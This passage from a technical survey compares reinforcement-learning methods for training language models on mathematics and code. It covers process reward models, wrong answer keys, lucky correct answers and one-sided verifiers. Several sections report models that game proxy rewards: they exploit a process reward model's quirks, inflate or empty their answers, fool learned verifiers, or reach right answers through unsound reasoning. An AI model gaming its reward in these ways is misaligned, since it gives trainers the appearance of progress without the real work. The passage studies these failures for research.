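In the original group for the primes problem, two rollouts were correct, three counted 1 as a prime, two omitted 19 and one omitted 2. Suppose that each token in one of the rollouts that counted 1 has a similarity of 0.9 to rollouts that contain the same item and 0.4 to the rest. Both correct rollouts list 19, as do three of the other five wrong ones, so the token "19" has s⁺ = 0.9 and s⁻ = 0.7. With q = 0.5, its score is +0.1. The token "1" appears in neither correct rollout but in two of the other wrong ones, so it has s⁺ = 0.4, s⁻ = 0.6 and a score of −0.1. If the batch has a mean score of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the advantage of "19" rises from −0.58 to +1.42 and that of "1" falls from −0.58 to −2.58.

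Adding the score can reverse the direction of the update for individual tokens, which multiplying by a positive weight cannot do. In this example, it makes part of a wrong answer more likely, which is useful because that part was right. The direction still depends on the verifier, because swapping the correct and wrong labels would swap s⁺ and s⁻. But SAEPO also rewards anything else that happens to be more common in the correct rollouts, such as a layout that both used.

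Zhao and colleagues prove that the difference s⁺ − s⁻ is positive on average when solutions with similar internal states succeed more often than the prompt's success rate p. The difference is therefore a good guide to credit only if similar features go with similar chances of success, which a well-trained SAE does not guarantee. To test this, they had a language model introduce one error into each of 304 correct steps, for example by changing 8 × 3 = 24 to 8 × 3 = 25. The average score of the edited tokens fell by 0.58 standard deviations. Correcting errors in 120 other steps raised it by 0.16. The introduced errors also reduced how often the model went on to a correct answer, from 74 to 17 per cent of the time.

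This is direct evidence that a score built from SAE features can respond to whether a step is right, which RFGO has not shown for its own score. It doesn't show that any one feature represents correctness. The score's response may come mostly from the comparison with checked rollouts, because 25 will rarely appear at that point in a correct solution.

The two methods also seem to treat connecting words differently. ReasonScore looks for features active around words such as "but" and "wait". On algebra problems, one of SAEPO's lowest-scoring features fired on "So" and "But", and others fired on phrases such as "can we" and on forms of "to be". The highest-scoring features fired on words such as "calculate" and "denominator". Comparing correct and wrong solutions gives little weight to words that appear equally in both, even if those words are typical of reasoning.

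### SAEPO's results

Zhao and colleagues trained three models with GRPO and with GSPO, a variant that applies the clipping to whole rollouts. The figures are average accuracies in per cent over six mathematics and two programming benchmarks:

| Model | Algorithm | Maths, without SAEPO | Maths, with SAEPO | Code, without SAEPO | Code, with SAEPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | GRPO | 35.56 | 38.68 | 8.47 | 9.11 |
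| Qwen3 1.7B | GSPO | 36.63 | 39.55 | 7.69 | 8.21 |
| Qwen3 4B | GRPO | 48.43 | 49.97 | 12.11 | 17.68 |
| Qwen3 4B | GSPO | 47.73 | 50.15 | 13.03 | 16.60 |
| OLMo 3 7B | GRPO | 35.29 | 41.92 | 8.25 | 10.32 |
| OLMo 3 7B | GSPO | 41.71 | 43.07 | 10.16 | 12.08 |

SAEPO improved all twelve averages. The largest gain in mathematics, 6.63 points, came on OLMo 3, where plain GRPO had done much worse than plain GSPO and SAEPO brought GRPO to about the same level. The largest gain in code, 5.57 points, came entirely from one benchmark of 228 programming problems, where the number solved rose from 25 to 52. The score on the other code benchmark fell slightly. A gain of two or three points in mathematics is more representative. On the smallest model, the average gain over three random seeds was 3.3 points, and SAEPO was ahead on every seed.

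A control experiment reversed the sign of the scores, and accuracy in mathematics dropped to 25.5 per cent, ten points below plain GRPO. Reversing random noise only gives more random noise, so the 13-point gap in accuracy between the original and reversed scores shows that the scores carry information. The same test would be an easy addition to the evidence on RFGO's proxy reward.

The features seem to contribute less than the comparison. Using the model's raw activations instead of SAE features still gave 36.5 per cent accuracy, keeping about a third of the gain. The result also depends on the strength of the score. Doubling it from 2 to 4 reduced accuracy to 35.8 per cent, roughly the level of plain GRPO. The extra computation takes only 1.1 seconds per training step of about 80 seconds, although the method first requires a trained SAE.

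### Process reward models

SAEPO provides no training signal when every solution in a group is wrong. A process reward model (PRM) can still score each step of these solutions, but its scores are proxy rewards. PRMs are learned models, usually trained on steps labelled by people or an automatic procedure. Some estimate the chance that the solution will succeed, and others predict where the first error occurs.

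In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) tested what happens when this proxy replaces the verifier. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, rewarding each rollout with the product of its step scores from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a widely used PRM. On hard problems, where every rollout still failed after one pass of ordinary GRPO, the PRM's reward rose quickly while the verifier's stayed nearly flat.

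The flat verifier score is weaker evidence of reward hacking than it looks. On these problems it also stayed near zero with ordinary GRPO and with the researchers' own method, VeriGate. A second PRM, Math-Shepherd, which had no part in the training, gives a clearer picture:

| Training | Score from the PRM used in training | Score from Math-Shepherd | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM score as the only reward | 0.508 | 0.033 | 0.017 |
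| VeriGate | 0.201 | 0.142 | 0.016 |

The model trained only on the PRM's score was rated much higher by that PRM and much lower by the other, so it had probably learned the first PRM's peculiarities. Among its wrong answers, those with high PRM scores were longer and had more steps than those with low scores. When the researchers trained the same model on ordinary problems using only the PRM's score, its accuracy on GSM8K was 31.2 per cent, compared with 71.1 per cent for GRPO. A 7-billion-parameter model lost almost no accuracy, so the damage varies a lot between training runs.

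Models also exploited PRMs in other experiments. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained models on AIME problems using only PRM scores. The scores rose above 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4 per cent, and the researchers attribute 43 per cent of the increase to style. The low accuracy alone would not be surprising, because the AIME is very hard for the small model they used. When they paired solutions with unrelated questions, one PRM's scores fell by about 0.8, but scores from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the PRM used in VeriGate, mostly stayed the same. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), a model trained with a conventional PRM collapsed after about 30 iterations into giving empty or extremely short answers. Exploiting a PRM therefore doesn't always make answers longer, although *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) names excessive length as the typical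 risk.

### VeriGate

VeriGate uses the PRM only when the verifier has rejected every rollout in a group. A mixed group gets ordinary GRPO advantages, and an all-correct group gets no signal, because Agrawal and colleagues regard such problems as solved. In an all-wrong group, step j of rollout i gets an advantage based on the PRM scores r of that step and all later ones:

$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k=j}^{S_i} r_{i,k}, \qquad A_{i,j} = \frac{c_{i,j} - \bar c}{\sigma_c}$$

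S_i is the number of steps in the rollout, and c̄ and σ_c are the mean and standard deviation of c over all steps in the group. All tokens in a step share its advantage. The sum credits a step for good work in later steps, much as RFGO's token weighting takes later sentences into account.

For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, about 46 per cent of the MATH problems gave all-wrong groups before training and 40 per cent after one pass of GRPO, so the PRM had plenty of groups to act on. These are averages over the six benchmarks in the main comparison:

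| Reward | Where the PRM applies | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier only (GRPO) | Nowhere | 24.8% |
| One PRM score per rollout | Every group | 10.0% |
| One PRM score per rollout | All-wrong groups | 26.7% |
| PRM scores for each step | Every group | 21.7% |
| PRM scores for each step (VeriGate) | All-wrong groups | 27.8% |

The gate accounts for most of the difference. With it, a reward that had ruined the model slightly improved on GRPO, even without step-level credit. This is encouraging for RFGO, which restricts its proxy in nearly the same way, because it suggests that an exploitable score can be fairly harmless, and perhaps useful, if the verifier still controls the mixed groups. However, the PRM was trained on labelled steps, so the result doesn't show that a score based on reasoning words would help.

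Agrawal and colleagues report improvements over GRPO of about 20 per cent for this model and 12 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter one, averaging the relative gains on the six benchmarks. The average score rose by 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points respectively. The larger model's biggest relative gain was 50 per cent on the AIME, which corresponds to solving three problems instead of two.

The gate applies the PRM to the problems where the PRM's scores are least reliable. On MATH-500, high scores mostly went to correct solutions. On two harder collections, the scores matched correctness much less well, and many correct solutions got low scores.

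### One all-wrong group and one mixed group

The four failed rollouts that illustrated RFGO's proxy reward also show how the other methods differ. The first omitted 2, the second argued at length that 1 is a prime, the third quickly listed the primes but left out 19, and the fourth counted 1 as a prime after a shorter explanation. Suppose a PRM scores the final addition in each rollout 0.8, each list of primes 0.4, and each explanation step 0.5. The second rollout has two explanation steps before its list, and the fourth has one.

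Under VeriGate, the additions get an advantage of −0.99, the lists −0.08, and the explanatory steps +1.05 or, at the start of the longest rollout, +2.19. The opening of the argument that 1 is a prime is therefore reinforced most, mainly because three more steps follow it. The additions are correct and have the highest PRM scores, but they come last and are penalised. Agrawal and colleagues prove that shifting or rescaling all the values of c in a group leaves the advantages unchanged. This invariance doesn't protect against extra steps, which raise c only for the steps before them. Looking ahead still helped in their experiments, where the average fell from 27.8 to 25.3 per cent without it.

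For a mixed group, suppose the third rollout had included 19 and reached 77. The table gives the advantages in both cases:

| Method | All four wrong | Third correct: its tokens | Third correct: tokens of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFGO's proxy reward | 0, +1.41, −1.41 and 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| RFGO's token weighting | 0 | +1.39 to +2.08 | −0.46 to −0.69 |
| SAEPO | 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 plus twice the token's score |
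| VeriGate | −0.99 to +2.19, depending on the step | +1.73 | −0.58 |

In the mixed group, RFGO's proxy and VeriGate use only the verifier's reward. SAEPO changes only the wrong rollouts, since there is no second correct rollout to pair with the correct one. In the all-wrong group, token weighting and SAEPO do not update the model, while RFGO's proxy and VeriGate reinforce some part of a wrong answer.

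### The price of staying close to the verifier

A score derived from the contrast between correct and wrong rollouts is unavailable when a group's rollouts are all correct or all wrong. For a prompt with a success rate of 0.01, SAEPO can score only about 7 per cent of the rollouts in groups of eight, and nearly all of those belong to groups with a single success, where the balance factor is 0.25. RFGO's proxy covers the remaining 92 per cent of groups, but its ranking there is useful only if the chosen features happen to favour better attempts. VeriGate covers almost the same groups with a score based on labelled steps from other problems. Those labels are a better basis for a score than a list of reasoning words, but less reliable than checking the answer to the current problem.

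All-correct groups offer a safer place for a learned score. Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *PAPO*, had a language model grade the reasoning as fatally flawed, largely correct or fully correct, with a reference solution to hand. Used as the only reward, these grades led to ever longer answers, and accuracy fell from 29.6 to 2.4 per cent within 100 steps while the reward reached its maximum. PAPO therefore compares the grades only among correct rollouts and adds the result to the ordinary advantage:

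$$A_i = A_i^{\text{result}} + A_i^{\text{process}}$$

The second term is zero for every wrong rollout, so the grades can never make a wrong answer more likely, but they can make a correct one less likely. If seven of eight rollouts are correct and one of the seven gets a lower grade than the other six, its advantage is 0.38 − 2.45 = −2.07. Trainers may want this when an answer is right by luck, but a mistaken grade would lower the advantage of a sound solution by the same amount.

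With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, this raised the best score on OlympiadBench from 46.3 to 51.3 per cent. A 3-billion-parameter model from another family gained 5.2 points. Multiplying the grade by the verifier's reward also excludes wrong answers, but it reached only 46.7 per cent on the Qwen model. Tan and colleagues attribute this to the large gap between correct and wrong answers, which then outweighs the differences in grade within mixed groups. Their results also count against VeriGate's choice to ignore all-correct groups. During ordinary training, the share of rollouts with zero advantage rose from about 40 to 69 per cent as the model solved more problems on every attempt. In all-wrong groups, PAPO gives zero advantage, as GRPO does.

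## When the verifier is wrong or missing

A final-answer check can't detect a faulty step that happens to lead to the right answer. In an example from *PRIME* (2026), a benchmark for verifiers, a model asked for the area of a circle with radius 2 uses the circumference formula, 2πr, and gets 4π, which is also the area. The verifier returns 1, and if some other rollouts in the group failed, GRPO makes the wrong formula more likely.

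### Right answers reached by luck

Luck explains few of the successes on easy problems but may explain most of them on hard ones. Suppose a model writes a sound solution with probability q, and an unsound solution still ends in the right answer with probability g. The share of correct answers that are lucky is then

$$\frac{(1-q)\,g}{q + (1-q)\,g}$$

With g = 0.02, this share is 2 per cent when q is 0.5 and 66 per cent when q is 0.01. GRPO makes the problem worse because a lone success is the most likely to be lucky and also gets the largest advantage, +2.65 in a group of eight.

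Hand checks show the same pattern. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), researchers read correct answers to MATH problems and judged the reasoning faulty or incomplete in about 8 per cent of them. The figure was 30 per cent at the hardest of the five difficulty levels, and about 30 per cent for problems on which only one of 256 attempts had been right.

Multiple-choice questions are worse, because a guess is often right. With four options and g = 0.25, a fifth of the correct answers are lucky even when q is 0.5. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) recommends adding more wrong options and making them more tempting, so that flawed reasoning is less likely to produce the correct answer.

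Open-ended answers are much harder to guess, but a model may remember them. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts the flaws in correct-answer solutions from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model into six kinds. The most common was applying an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by x without ruling out zero. Another kind, the "miracle step", is a sudden jump to the right answer after working that doesn't lead there. When the researchers made the model answer without any reasoning, the right answer was among its 64 most likely answers for 83 per cent of the problems with miracle steps and 63 per cent of those with other flaws, so memory probably plays a part.

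Stronger models from 2025 had the same flaws, though less often. Mang and colleagues collected 32 problems on which the Qwen3 model had reached every correct answer through unsound reasoning. On these problems, GPT-5's reasoning was unsound in 4 of 29 cases and o4-mini's in 12 of 25. Their standard is strict, since a mathematician might forgive an unstated condition that turns out to hold.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that answer-only rewards nevertheless favour rigorous reasoning. There is a good case for this, since sound solutions always pass and so get higher advantages on average than unsound ones, which pass only sometimes. But this helps only if the model writes some sound solutions, because when it writes none (q = 0), every success is lucky.

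Accuracy can also rise when the reasoning contributes little to it. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) identifies tasks on which the trained model's reasoning barely affected its answers and did not make them verifiable. On these tasks, separate models trained to answer directly came within about five percentage points of the reasoning model's accuracy on average. On tasks where the reasoning did matter or was verifiable, accuracy was 18 points lower without it.

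### Training on one problem

The one-problem experiments in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* isolate the effect a lucky success can have. On the geometry problem, the model answered only "40". A sound solution has to use two parallel lines, a 130° angle and a right angle, but the number is easy to guess because 130 − 90 = 40.

The researchers trained the model on this problem alone for 58 steps. The average response shrank from 510.7 tokens to 45.7, mostly within the first 20 steps. Accuracy on MATH-500 then fell from 65.0 to 48.4 per cent, on AMC from 39.8 to 25.3 and on OlympiadBench from 30.7 to 21.9. The model had learned to skip the working, even on other problems. Because the responses shrank before accuracy fell, the researchers suggest monitoring response length as an early warning.

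Two details of the set-up probably sped up the collapse. The paper's version of GRPO divides each rollout's contribution by its length, so a token in a ten-token answer gets 50 times the weight of a token in a 500-token answer with the same advantage. The problem also never changed, so answering "40" worked every time. In ordinary training, a fixed guess is right for very few problems, but a model could still learn to guess if enough answers were guessable.

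The table shows all ten runs on single hard problems, with the average over the five benchmarks used to test RFGO.

| Training reward, start to end | MATH-500 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 64.0 | 31.1 |
| 0.00 to 0.00 | 64.0 | 31.4 |
| 0.00 to 0.00 | 63.6 | 33.1 |
| 0.00 to 0.00 | 62.8 | 31.2 |
| 0.43 to 0.99 | 71.4 | 39.8 |
| 0.00 to 0.99 | 70.2 | 35.5 |
| 0.00 to 0.98 | 67.6 | 34.2 |
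| 0.02 to 1.00 | 66.2 | 33.2 |
| 0.00 to 0.99 | 61.8 | 29.5 |
| 0.00 to 0.98 | 59.2 | 32.2 |
| 0.02 to 1.00 | 48.0 | 26.0 |

When the reward stayed at zero, the model barely changed, so an all-wrong group is fairly harmless under GRPO. The risk begins once a rollout is rewarded. Among the runs where the reward rose, four improved on MATH-500 and three got worse, one by 16 points. By contrast, all 20 runs on single easy or medium problems ended above the untrained model, with scores between 64.6 and 72.0.

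Part of the benefit may come from something simple that any rewarded problem could teach the model, such as how to present its final answer. On the Minerva benchmark, the untrained model scored 16.2 per cent, and the runs without reward scored between 16.5 and 18.4. All 27 runs with a rising reward scored between 21.7 and 27.2, including the one that fell to 48.0 on MATH-500.

In ordinary training on many problems, a model often fails to learn a hard problem from a few successes. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, studied problems that three small models initially solved less than 10 per cent of the time. On between 17 and 30 per cent of these problems, the models received some reward during training but still had success rates below 10 per cent at the end. Using exactly one correct and seven wrong rollouts per problem in each update,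 with earlier successes replayed where necessary, did not close the gap between these problems and other hard ones.

The correct rollouts on these problems often contained faulty steps, and their gradients had little in common with those from other problems. The researchers attribute this to flawed internal representations. Lucky guesses would also fit these observations, because learning a guess that works for one problem doesn't help the model solve others. The researchers add that with longer training, the reward on some of these problems did rise sharply, but validation performance fell, much as in the worst one-problem runs.

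### Wrong answer keys

The verifier can also reject a correct solution because the answer key is wrong. In one of the harmful hard problems from the same paper as the geometry case, Henry takes nine pills a day for 14 days. Four cost $1.50 each and the other five $7.00 each, so he spends $41 a day and $574 in total. The question asks for the total, but the key gives 41.

If seven rollouts answer 574 and one forgets to multiply by 14, the mistaken rollout matches the wrong key and gets an advantage of +2.65, while each correct solution gets −0.38. If all eight answer 574, the group counts as all-wrong and GRPO learns nothing from it, which is better than reinforcing the mistake. RL-ZVP or a baseline from outside the group would penalize all eight correct solutions. The remedies for all-wrong groups therefore depend more on accurate keys than plain GRPO does.

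Wrong answer keys can be common. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) checked 600 examples from BIRD, a training set for translating questions into database queries, and had to correct 62 per cent of them. Training on the original examples instead of the corrected ones lowered accuracy by 5 to 12 per cent across five models.

They also re-examined the wrong answer keys from *Spurious Rewards*, on which Qwen2.5-Math-7B had improved surprisingly well. At least 16 per cent of these keys were correct, often because a problem had several valid answers or the checking program missed an equivalent form. They removed the correct keys and trained the same model on the remaining 12,769 problems. It scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than when trained on clean data, and about the same as when they rewarded any answer in a box.

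Using random whole numbers as answer keys did more damage, leaving the model 6.7 to 27.8 per cent below its untrained accuracy. This is probably because almost every group then has all its answers marked wrong, and the few rewards go to unusual answers that happen to match the key, giving them very large advantages.

Other experiments seem to contradict this. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), training still worked well with 60 per cent of the keys randomly altered, but with 90 per cent altered it did worse than training on a single correct example. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced keys with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. Qwen models kept improving in mathematics and science with up to 70 per cent of keys wrong, while Llama models got worse once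 50 per cent were wrong.

The results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. A model can improve a lot with half its answer keys wrong and still end up a few points behind one trained with clean keys, which is roughly what Zhu and Kang found. Rahman and colleagues found that a Llama model's training reward in mathematics rose almost equally fast however many keys were wrong, so the reward curve did not show that the model was learning wrong answers. The same model's correct answers often came with reasoning that did not support them.

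### Verifiers that can only prove failure

Many checks are reliable in one direction only. A program that fails a unit test certainly has a bug, but one that passes two tests may fail a third. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, call such verifiers one-sided and measured three kinds on answers from two Qwen3 models:

| Check | Rejected answers that were wrong | Accepted answers that were wrong | Wrong answers that the check caught |
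|---|---|---|---|
| Public unit tests, three code benchmarks | 100% | 20–67% | 82–91% |
| Format and range rules, logic puzzles | 100% | 73–78% | 35–56% |
| The model checking its own mathematics | 96–97% | 44–46% | 9–13% |

GRPO treats every accepted answer as correct and would reinforce all of these mistakes. Negative-Only Policy Optimization (NOPO) learns only from the rejected answers. If c of the G rollouts in a group pass, it minimises

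$$L = \frac{c}{G}\cdot\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i:\,r_i=0}\frac{2}{\beta}\log\big(1+e^{\beta\Delta_i}\big), \qquad \Delta_i = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i)}$$

Here y_i is rollout i. The sum runs over the failed rollouts and pushes their probabilities down. The push weakens once a rollout is less likely than under the reference model, and β sets how gradually it fades. With β = 0.1, the push drops to 24 per cent of its initial strength when Δ reaches −20. In a 500-token answer, that Δ corresponds to an average reduction in probability of about 4 per cent per token.

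NOPO weights each failed rollout by c/G, the share of rollouts in the group that passed. If two of eight rollouts pass, each of the six failures gets a weight of 0.25, for a total of 1.5. If all eight fail, the weight is 0, and if all eight pass, there are no failures to weight. In general, the total weight is G times m(1 − m), where m = c/G, so NOPO has no signal in exactly the groups where GRPO has none.

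Xu and colleagues chose this deliberately, because a group with no passing answer gives no indication of where the probability taken from the failed answers should go. Removing the factor, so that all-wrong groups count fully, lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's average score from 52.1 to 49.4 per cent. The factor also changes the weights of mixed groups, so all-wrong groups may not account for the whole difference. Nie and colleagues got good results with a fixed penalty for every wrong rollout, but their method also reinforced correct rollouts, which may have helped direct the freed probability toward useful answers.

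The benefit depends on how many attempts the model gets. The table gives the percentage of problems that the 4-billion-parameter model solved at least once, judged by the full set of hidden tests:

| Training | CodeContests, 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 512 attempts | LiveCodeBench, 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 512 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 41.2 | 51.1 | 26.0 | 34.4 | 42.3 |
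| GRPO | 37.2 | 43.8 | 48.5 | 29.4 | 36.2 | 41.7 |
| NOPO | 26.9 | 50.5 | 67.0 | 25.3 | 39.6 | 50.9 |

With a single attempt, GRPO is clearly better despite its false rewards, and NOPO hardly improves on the untrained model. With many attempts, NOPO solves far more problems, presumably because it rules out failures without concentrating on a few answers.

The models in the table were tested on the same problems they were trained on, although training used only the public tests. In a fairer comparison, models were trained on CodeContests and tested on three other code benchmarks. With 16 attempts, NOPO averaged 29.5 per cent, compared with 23.3 for GRPO and 23.7 for the untrained model. NOPO needs a check that catches many failures. With the self-checking model, which missed about nine wrong answers in ten, NOPO scored 0.9 points above GRPO in one case and 0.5 below in the other.

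### When every rollout passes

An exact final-answer check passes lucky solutions as well as sound ones, so a second signal that tracked validity would be useful in an all-correct group. It would be even more useful with a one-sided verifier, because some of the eight passing answers may be wrong.

Agreement between rollouts is one possible training signal when the verifier is wrong or missing. In *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2026) first tested whether agreement tracks validity. For each of 126 problems, they took two correct solutions: the one most similar to the other correct solutions in wording and meaning, and the one least similar. Annotators who did not know which was which found unresolved errors or insufficient support in 22 per cent of the most similar solutions and 35 per cent of the least similar.

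The researchers then added an agreement bonus to the reward of correct rollouts only. In an all-wrong group, no rollout gets the bonus, so it can't reinforce a popular mistake there. In an all-correct group, the bonus determines the ranking unless some answers break the format rules. As with RFGO's feature scores, small differences in agreement can produce large advantages.

After training, annotators compared solutions to 100 problems that several models had all answered correctly. They judged 18 per cent of solutions unsound with the bonus and 32 per cent with plain GRPO. Over three seeds, average accuracy rose from 51.6 to 53.4 per cent for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 74.7 to 76.1 per cent for a 4-billion-parameter one, but it varied between seeds by about as much, so this improvement is less clear. Son and colleagues acknowledge that scoring by agreement gives high scores to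 shared errors and low scores to original proofs.

A judge that reads the reasoning can avoid this. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) trained models on questions with images and counted an answer only if it was correct and the reasoning supported it. Ordinary answer rewards raised accuracy but left this score unchanged at 47.4 per cent. Scoring each rollout separately raised it to 52.3 per cent, and ranking the correct rollouts for a question against one another raised it to 54.7 per cent.

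Mang and colleagues instead graded the whole solution against a rubric written for each problem. This reduced miracle steps by 71 per cent. On the 2024 AIME, the share of problems with at least one correct and sound solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7 to 62.6 per cent.

RFGO also ranks the rollouts in all-correct groups, where its score could in principle favor sounder solutions. But the RFGO paper evaluates the method only by final-answer accuracy, which can't show whether the correct solutions became sounder. A blind comparison like Son and colleagues' would test this directly.

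### Tasks without a cheap verifier

There may be no program that can check an essay, a research plan or a long factual answer, so training has to rely on a proxy. Rahman and colleagues tested two common ones, the model's confidence and its majority answer. Rewarding confidence made performance collapse in every setting. Rewarding agreement with the majority answer gave lasting gains only for models with extra pretraining in mathematics. A general Qwen model improved in science at first but collapsed after about 500 steps.

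Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on written-out reasoning before reinforcement learning, and it then improved even when rewarded for matching the majority answer. Fine-tuning on the same problems with only the final solutions did not lead to this improvement. The quality of a proxy therefore depends partly on the model that produces it.

Another option is a learned verifier, which can accept correct answers in unexpected forms. But its accuracy on a fixed set of answers is a poor guide to how reliable it will be during training. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that learned verifiers for mathematics were considerably more accurate than rule-based ones on fixed answers. During training, however, the model discovered patterns that the learned verifiers wrongly accepted, and its reward rose without a matching improvement in its answers.

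A convincing check must therefore include answers written after training on the proxy, and it should judge them by a standard that the proxy did not learn from. The blind audit by Son and colleagues meets both conditions. *Features as Rewards* meets only the first, because the grader that its probes learned from also judged the final model.

RFGO's feature score has passed neither kind of check. Without a verifier, it would have to rank the rollouts in every group, and it would lose its main safeguard because no groups with mixed rewards would remain to correct it.
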